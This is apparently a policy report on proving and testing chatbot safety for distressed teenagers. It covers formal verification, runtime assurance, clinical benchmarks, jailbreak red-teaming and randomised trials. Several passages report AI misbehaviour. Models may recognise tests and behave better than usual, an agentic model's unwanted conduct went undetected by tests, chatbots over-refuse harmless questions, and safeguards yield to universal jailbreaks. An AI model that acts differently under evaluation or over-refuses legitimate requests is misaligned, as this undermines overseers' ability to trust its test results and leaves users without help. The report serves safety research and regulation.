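Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to apply the same principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. People could then trust the action without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Their plan depends on the claim that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely.

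*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task of showing that an AI is safe into three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The result may be a proof that a harm cannot happen or an upper limit on its probability.

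For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, with a range for everything that varies between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The verifier would have to show that no combination of meals, exercise and patient characteristics within those ranges leads the AI to give too much insulin. If a patient has a stomach illness that the equations leave out, the guarantee no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model need not be complete, but they want it to cover all effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

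The largest public test of these ideas was supposed to be *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

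The programme has since changed course. Its then director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that there was little point in training specialised models for the task. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now has eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to contain AI agents.

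None of these reasons shows that the mathematics failed. But most current work concerns proofs about conventional software and hardware, which is much closer to Necula's problem than to proving that an AI is safe. Engineers already have good evidence that such proofs can work. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained red-team attacks, including on a manned helicopter.

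### What researchers can prove about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than ordinary software because nobody wrote its behaviour down as a series of readable steps. The best-known early success concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers explored replacing a table of advice larger than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict.

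Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so a dangerous one could lie between any two tests. They wrote a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property is proved.

The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal nodes, each of which passes on its value if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once every node's state is fixed as "on" or "off", the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. However, 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by splitting a node into its two cases only when it has to. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the nodes.

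Katz and colleagues proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They found a counterexample to a different property, an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Some proofs took days, and a few attempts ran out of time. The proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision would also require a model of how both aircraft fly.

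Verification tools have improved enormously since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The table shows the best tool's results on some of the competition's problems:

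| Network's task | Property to prove or refute | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | Advice is correct in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating an aircraft part's remaining life | Estimate responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Controlling a simulated drone | Flight remains stable | 80 of 80 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | Slight changes to one image do not change the answer | 160 of 200 |
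| Recognising objects, on deliberately hard problems | Same | 38 of 60 |

Some of the competition's networks are much larger, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). But a proof about such a network usually covers only one picture and small changes to its pixels, so a proof about a photo of one dog provides no guarantee for a photo of another. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, but these were image classifiers with only two or three layers.

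Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can find one or rule one out quickly in every case. The result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the rapid progress on ACAS Xu. In practice, tools for large networks usually give up some completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. Such a tool should never certify a false property, but it may return no answer for a true one.

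Verifiers can also have bugs. One tool in the 2026 competition gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as Necula did for programs from untrusted sources.

### Why text is harder

Language models pose a further problem for verification because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 fragments. A verifier that can only send messages and read replies may have to try every one in the worst case.

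A large number of possible inputs doesn't in itself rule out verification. ACAS Xu has infinitely many, but they are distances, angles and speeds, so the verifier can reason about a whole range of them at once. Sentences have no such obvious ranges, since one like "I can't do this any more" may be about doing algebra or about living.

One of the competition's problem sets, safeNLP, converts each sentence into 30 numbers that represent its meaning. Its designers generate paraphrases of a sentence and draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. A verifier then tries to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box the same way. The networks identify medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. A company could build a crisis detector on the same principle, and might prove that it responds to every point in a box around "I want to kill myself".

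Such a proof would rule out some failures that tests might miss. But a teenager's own words might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that converts words into numbers. The network that safeNLP verifies has a single hidden layer of 128 nodes. Researchers have also begun to certify parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified results about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These results apply only near a handful of sample texts, and they fall far short of showing what a modern chatbot will tell a user.

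For many chatbots, the claim "it never encourages self-harm" is probably also false, because the model picks its words partly at random. Unless the developer excludes unlikely words, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, however small. No one can prove a false claim, so the developer would have to prove a limit on the probability of such replies instead, or put a check between the model and the user.

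### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can avoid proving anything about a complex controller if a simpler one is ready to take over. This approach, called runtime assurance, combines the complex controller with a monitor that checks for danger and a backup controller that engineers can verify. The F-16 fighter has such a system, with the pilot as the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright and pulls it up.

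The same idea could protect an aircraft that a neural network steers along a taxiway using camera images. Ladner and colleagues include such a network in their competition, but its images come from a second neural network that imitates the camera. Proofs about the steering therefore cover only images the second network can produce, and those images may not include the glare of a low sun.

With runtime assurance, the monitor could ignore the images and use a separate position sensor. Suppose the aircraft moves at 10 metres per second, the monitor and brakes take 0.6 seconds to respond, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. The aircraft then needs

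*10 × 0.6 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 31 metres*

to stop. If it is heading at most 5 degrees towards the edge of the taxiway, it will drift sideways by no more than 31 × sin 5°, or 2.7 metres. The monitor therefore has to brake before the wheels come within 2.7 metres of the edge. Engineers can prove that this rule keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whatever the neural network does, and the proof remains valid if the developer replaces the network every week.

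The proof still depends on its assumptions. On a wet surface that halves the braking force, the aircraft needs 56 metres to stop and may drift 4.9 metres, so the original rule would let it leave the taxiway. Designers can always use the larger margin that a wet surface requires, but the backup will then interrupt more often when nothing is wrong.

In a chatbot, the monitor could be a crisis detector and the backup a fixed message, written by clinicians, with the number of a crisis line. A developer could prove that whenever the detector raises an alarm, the user receives only this message and no output from the language model. This guarantee is useful because no prompt could override it, but it applies only after an alarm, and the developer cannot prove that the detector will recognise every crisis. The detector has to infer a state of mind from text, whereas the aircraft's monitor needs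 only a position and a heading, which instruments can measure.

The backup is also less certain to be safe for a chatbot than for an aircraft. An aircraft that has stopped on an empty taxiway is usually out of danger. A teenager who has just confided in a chatbot and receives a standard message with a helpline number may call it, or may feel rejected and close the window. Engineers cannot prove which will happen, so choosing a backup requires evidence of how people respond to it.

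### Can anyone write the rule?

The main objection to proving that a chatbot is safe is that nobody can express "does not harm a person's mental health" in mathematical form. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises a broader objection, quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The point about physics would apply to every proof about a physical machine. Engineers still use such proofs because they can often check the assumptions, for instance by measuring how well an aircraft brakes.

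The narrower objection, about mental health, is much stronger. A formula itself is easy enough to write. Ammann's thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. For a chatbot, this could be

*P(self-harm with the chatbot) − P(self-harm without it) ≤ δ*

where *δ* is the largest increase that the regulator will accept. To prove this, however, the verifier needs a world model that describes how a conversation changes a person's chance of self-harm. For the insulin pump, measurements of real patients can set limits on how far blood sugar will fall. Nobody has comparable limits for how a lonely fifteen-year-old will respond to a sentence.

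Making the model of users' reactions more cautious does not solve this problem. If the model allows for every reaction that scientists cannot rule out, almost any reply might harm someone, and no useful chatbot will pass. Limiting the model to typical reactions would let a chatbot pass, but the guarantee would leave out the unusual and vulnerable users who most need protection. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that social systems can be modelled precisely is least plausible here.

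A regulator could avoid modelling people by writing a rule about the chatbot's words, such as "no reply encourages self-harm". Encouragement has no mathematical definition, so the regulator might adopt a particular classifier and treat any reply it flags as a violation. The proof then becomes almost trivial, because the company can install the same classifier as a filter and show that no flagged reply gets through. But if the classifier misses one harmful reply in 100, the filter will too, so the regulator still has to test the classifier's accuracy.

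Even a simple specification can be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that the networks never rate "no conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the networks violated this rule. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour was judged acceptable. Here the verifier exposed a faulty rule, but if a rule is too lax, a proof may succeed without revealing the problem.

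Producing proofs has become much easier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No person could read a proof that long carefully, but anyone who trusts the checker needs to examine only the statement of the hypothesis and the definitions behind it. The statement takes one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means since 1859.

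For ordinary software, the main obstacle is shifting from writing proofs to specifying what to prove. In 1996, Necula and Lee worried about who would produce the proofs. Thirty years later, Ammann expects AI agents to produce them in bulk, and writes that trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. For large neural networks, proving is also still an obstacle. Better AI mathematicians will help, but nobody knows whether every true property of a network has a proof short enough to write down. For mental health, specifying was always the harder part, and AI that is better at proving theorems does not make it easier to say how much reliance on a chatbot is too much.

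Some rules legislators have already written, such as the one-hour limit on a child's session in Adam's Law, would make good specifications. A regulator could publish these rules in a formal language, as Necula's computer owner publishes a safety policy, and require proof that the software around the model obeys them. It could also require proof that a stop command always works and that no reply bypasses the crisis filter. The regulator would have to write or at least approve the specifications itself, since a company that chooses its own can prove something true but unimportant. It would also need to look for gaps, such as a limit that a child can avoid by opening a second account when the hour is up.

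## Laboratory tests of models and their safeguards

Nobody can prove how a chatbot will answer a distressed teenager, so its developer has to test it. The developer can do much of this testing before release and without real users. Testers send the model prepared messages, or have another program play the user, and then grade the replies.

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) tested how well three models judged possible replies to suicidal people, and two did about as well as mental health professionals. A behaviour test measures what a model actually does, such as how it replies to a suicidal person, which the RAND study did not examine. Red-teaming of safeguards measures how hard it is to make a system break its rules.

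Passing a capability test shows that a model has the knowledge tested. For a dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Passing a behaviour test shows that the model acted acceptably in the situations tested. When red-teaming finds nothing, it shows that those testers did not get past the safeguards with the skill and time they had.

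Models can recognise a good reply but still fail to write one. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) paired replies that failed a requirement written by clinicians with replies that met it, then asked the model responsible for each failure to compare the two. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could pick out the reply that met the requirement once it was shown the requirement, but did not otherwise rate that reply as better. The model could not tell the two apart in only 4% of failures. A regulator who accepted a capability score as evidence of safe behaviour would therefore miss most of these failures.

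### Single questions and short exchanges

The simplest behaviour test is to ask a model one question and record the answer. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated how likely an answer to each was to help someone attempt suicide. According to 404 Media, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024 and counted how often each model answered directly.

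*Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that none of the three chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions. At intermediate risk levels, their answers did not follow the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones, and Gemini would not say which US state has the highest suicide rate. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found a similar pattern across four studies, with chatbots performing adequately at the extremes of risk and badly in the middle.

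Direct answers are easy to count, and the count is hard to dispute, but a direct answer is not always harmful, and a refusal can leave a suicidal person without help. A regulator that counted only refusals would have ranked Gemini best, although it was the least useful to a student or a worried parent. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, warns of another failure that such counts miss: a chatbot can pass a fixed test and still keep repeating one emergency number to a user who asks for any other option.

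In the first experiment in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, and asked models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, though no model gave stigmatising answers about people with everyday troubles. Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not predict how a model treats someone in conversation.

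Their second experiment was more like therapy. A psychiatrist wrote two messages for each of five symptoms, and the researchers also inserted these messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions. In one message, the user says he knows he is dead and wonders why everyone treats him normally. A reply passed if it told him he was probably alive, and no model's reply did. On average, the models responded appropriately at most 80% of the time, even with instructions drawn from clinical guidelines, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five commercial therapy chatbots did so about 50% of the time. Ten messages are too few to judge any one of those products, and developers have since replaced the models. The therapists' score is still useful because few tests include a human comparison.

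Developers run larger tests of their own. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported tests of a GPT-5 update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three topics. The table also shows OpenAI's estimates of how much bad replies decreased in real use.

| Topic | Acceptable replies before the update | After | Fall in failures in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
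|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose test conversations on which its models were likely to fail, so the 91% result does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. The models did improve, but for two of the three topics the improvement on the test was larger than OpenAI's own estimate of the improvement in actual use. A model trained to do better on a certain kind of hard case will naturally improve most on tests made of such cases.

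OpenAI graded these conversations with its own software, using its own definition of a good reply. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, and they found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about self-harm. But any two of these experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. A rule requiring 95% acceptable replies would mean little if a company could change its score by choosing a different clinician.

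### Whole conversations

A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night sends it many messages. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its safeguards weaken over many turns, and that Anthropic has also described difficulty in maintaining safety through a conversation. In its October 2025 update, OpenAI said its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it still described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

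Several large benchmarks published in 2026 examine conversations rather than single replies. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 situations that a teenager might bring to a chatbot, and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the refusal or continuing to press. The copies were identical up to that point, so consistent differences afterwards had to come from the teenager's response.

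The chatbots failed fairly often under pressure. When the teenager kept pressing, their failure rate rose by about 12 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness and on help with substance misuse. When he turned down help from other people, the chatbots' failure rate on discouraging emotional dependence rose by 18 points.

Mock and colleagues repeated all their tests with added instructions telling the model that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that it should put safety first. Overall failures fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Such instructions are easy to add, but they did not help with the failure that should worry legislators most. When users gave indirect signs of suicide risk, which could include a remark that life is not worth living, chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the instructions.

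The 43.3% figure overstates how many failures a teenager would meet in one conversation, because the researchers counted a requirement as failed if the chatbot failed it in any of about nine versions of a situation. In the versions that compared accepting help with declining it, for example, the failure rates without the instructions were 20% and 24%.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations, for which clinicians had written the user's messages and a list of what a good reply should contain. The best model met 88% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71%. Models rarely said anything harmful or preachy, but they fell short on calming the user and pointing to the right help. In 35% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out a specific step the clinicians wanted, such as a suitable crisis service. Even so,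 models offered some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of these conversations, though it was often generic.

One system in the benchmark had a filter that returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It blocked 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1% of conversations about planning a suicide. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded every missing reply as a success.

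Both of these benchmarks test models through developers' interfaces. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products instead. Most of the team work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. Their simulated users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, were thinking about suicide or planning it, and each conversation lasted 20 turns.

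| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

Character.AI and Replika are companion apps, and the others are general chatbots. One of the Character.AI characters was a deliberately hostile "bully", but the "best friend" did almost as badly. The results support stricter rules for companion apps, although a law limited to them would not have covered Grok. They also show that recognising a crisis is not enough, since Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them.

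It is harder to establish whether conversation length itself makes chatbots less safe. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. But the program playing the user was trying to provoke a failure, so later turns also followed more pressure. Rein and colleagues found lower scores for conversations with several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%), but the two groups covered different situations. When they asked clinicians to mark where in a conversation a chatbot went wrong, the clinicians agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

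*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), however, describes a separate safety system that monitors conversations for signs of risk. Its accuracy was not measurably worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in shorter ones. A developer may do better to add such a detector than to rely on the chatbot's own training. But even 18 turns is a short conversation for a companion app. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which human testers pushed one of Google's smaller models, and 18 of the 20 conversations contained a violation.

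### Attacks on safeguards

When testing for severe misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, testers assume the user wants to get past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had tested more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Institute measures, among other things, how long its specialists need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Every system it tested was still vulnerable to some bypass, and protection varied between companies.

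Developers also report improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming. It also refused fewer harmless requests, which matters because a model can look safe by refusing almost everything. A comparison with the previous model shows that the risk has fallen, but a regulator with an acceptance threshold needs to know how much risk remains.

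Since testers can defeat every system, a regulator could require that a safeguard withstand a set amount of testing, such as ten experienced testers working for 40 hours each. The regulator would have to specify the testers' skills, tools and access to the system, since a few hours of work by the Institute's staff is not comparable to a few hours by a company's own employees. Such a safeguard would also slow only the first attacker. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes until the developer repairs the fault.

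Testing whether a chatbot resists experts shows fairly little about how it will respond to a teenager who is not trying to defeat its safeguards and may ask again simply because he is upset. A chatbot can hold out against specialists for hours but still give in to his second or third plea.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

All these tests rely on a model behaving in the laboratory as it does with the public. It may not do so if it can tell that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. A test message may be tidier than a real one, or get to the alarming part too quickly, and a model that detects such cues could behave better than usual.

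*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early systematic study by Needham and colleagues (2025) of how models distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) later trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time in all six models, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at distinguishing tests from real use, so the problem will probably grow.

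Evaluation awareness has already reached commercial systems. The trade publication Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. By contrast, Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot recognising the audit in their 810 mental health conversations, and clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges they read as clearly artificial. That is encouraging, but a suspicion can affect a model's reply even if the model doesn't mention it.

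At best, 30,000 test conversations without a failure rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises 41% of them as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only about 17,700 conversations are evidence about real use, and the limit weakens modestly to about 1 in 5,900. If it recognises 99% of them, only 300 conversations count and the limit is 1 in 100. If recognising a test does not change the model's behaviour, the original limit stands. Testers usually cannot tell which of these cases applies.

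The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Such tasks should give a model fewer cues that it is being tested than invented ones would. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent would be real conversations with distressed teenagers, but companies cannot use these freely and a new company has none.

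Researchers can also alter the internal activity that a probe reads, a technique called steering, and check whether the model behaves worse when it no longer detects that it is being tested. Outside testers need deep access to the model to do this. If they rely on a probe that is right only 70% of the time, they may alter the wrong activity, and the change can affect other behaviour. Some testers look for mentions of a test in the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this method may not remain reliable. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade as models become more capable.

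The remaining option is a limited release under close observation. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, that had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Staff noticed because few people were using the model and the company was monitoring it. They paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A limited release is good engineering, but it does not satisfy a law that requires proof before anyone is exposed. It would also make children the first users of a companion chatbot for minors, whereas the first users of a coding tool are employees.

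### What a regulator could fix in a test protocol

When a regulator specifies the details of a test, companies have less room to choose an easy one. Regulators can learn a lot about which details matter from the 2026 benchmarks.

The test should cover the product that users will get, including its filters, hidden instructions and settings for minors. Mock and colleagues cut failures by more than 40% by adding instructions, without changing the underlying model, so testing the model alone could greatly overstate or understate the product's safety.

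The company should not see the test beforehand. Rein and colleagues published half of their 718 conversations and kept the other half private, so that they can detect models that have learned the public ones. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can record every message an examiner sends, so a regulator would need to replace its scenarios regularly. It could also keep only the characters and situations secret and let a program create new conversations from them each time, as *EMPATH* does with 34 characters and 140 sets of instructions.

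In pilot runs by Liao and colleagues, most simulated conversations had settled into a pattern by about turn 15, so a test of 200 turns might contain little more than one of 20. Longer tests need scripted events, such as a quarrel with a parent or a bad week at school. If the product remembers earlier chats, some tests should also spread the signs of danger over several conversations.

The simulated user also affects the score. Weilnhammer and colleagues first used Anthropic's models both to play the user and to grade. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With an OpenAI model in both roles, it scored 1.9. It was still the safest chatbot in the study, but the difference could decide whether a chatbot passes. A protocol could require at least two simulators from different developers, neither of them the maker of the product.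 It should also specify who checks that the simulators are realistic, which the Future of Life Institute's model bill leaves to the state agency. Clinicians, but no teenagers, approved the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*.

Most benchmarks use language models as graders, and regulators should look closely at how the designers checked these graders. The model that Mock and colleagues chose matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a requirement applied at all. Only 58 cases concerned the quality of the reply, and agreement on those was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions of harmful behaviour, which does not show whether the grader applied them correctly. Rein and colleagues checked more thoroughly by comparing 455 combinations of three models with clinicians' gradings.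 The best combination agreed with individual clinicians (0.73) more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

Even a grader that agrees with clinicians can give replies higher scores for being long. The top-ranked model in *DistressBench* wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to meet the listed requirements. After a simple correction for length, the model fell to seventh place. The correction may be too harsh, because useful steps such as a safety plan add length. But without some limit, a company could raise its model's score by making replies longer than a distressed teenager is likely to read.

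The pass mark needs more than one number. The best model in *DistressBench* met every requirement in only 40% of conversations and the median model in 2.3%, so requiring perfect replies would keep almost every model off the market. An average score would be too lenient, because a kind tone can offset a missing crisis referral. A regulator could instead set limits based on the severity of the harm, along with a separate minimum for referrals. It should not treat a score on deliberately hard cases as the failure rate in ordinary use.

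Each test result also has to be tied to a particular version of the product. OpenAI's score on psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92% with one update, and a later update could undo such a gain just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps change without public version numbers, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the study's mid-2026 findings still hold. A protocol could require an identifier for every version, a short set of tests after each update and the full set after a substantial one. Repeating a test costs little because programs play the users and do most of the grading. A regulator could also run the tests itself on the public product without warning the company.

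## Studies with human participants

Laboratory tests measure a chatbot's replies but not their effects on users, so a chatbot could pass every test and still make its users lonelier. Researchers can measure such effects with randomised trials, as makers of medicines do. They randomly assign some volunteers to use the chatbot and the rest to a comparison group, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. Several teams have run such trials since 2025. These trials can detect common effects that appear within weeks, but detecting rare and severe harm would require hundreds of thousands of participants.

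### Trials of chatbots

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

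For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose freely, but also less dependent. Across the whole trial, loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little. It is unclear whether the chatbot caused those two changes, because every participant used one, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes.

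Participants who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But beyond a daily minimum, participants chose how long to talk to it, and those who were growing lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers who confide in a chatbot every night.

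In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). The two-week group also saw more people in person, but changes in its general wellbeing and emotional state did not differ significantly from those in the one-day group.

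This is good evidence that even a chatbot used for homework and recipes can affect people's social lives, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,570 people in each to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably, although measuring each person several times, as they did, reduces that number. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The results were similar after correcting for this, but participants also knew which group they were in, which can't be corrected for. The design also requires people who already use the product, so a company could not use it before a first release.

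The most promising evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), symptoms among Therabot users fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns.

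Those percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on a waiting list often improve too. The effect is the difference in improvement between the two groups. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list also can't show whether the benefit came from the therapy or from the comfort of having something to talk to.

The choice of comparison matters just as much for AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, more than YouTube or journaling did and about as much as a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had briefly met first. College students given a wellness companion for six weeks felt better than students without one.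 A company free to choose its own comparison could test its companion against no companion rather than against human contact.

None of this rules out harm that develops slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. A chatbot might comfort someone tonight but reduce the time they spend with friends over a year, and trials of a few weeks cannot show whether it does.

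### Why a survey cannot settle the question

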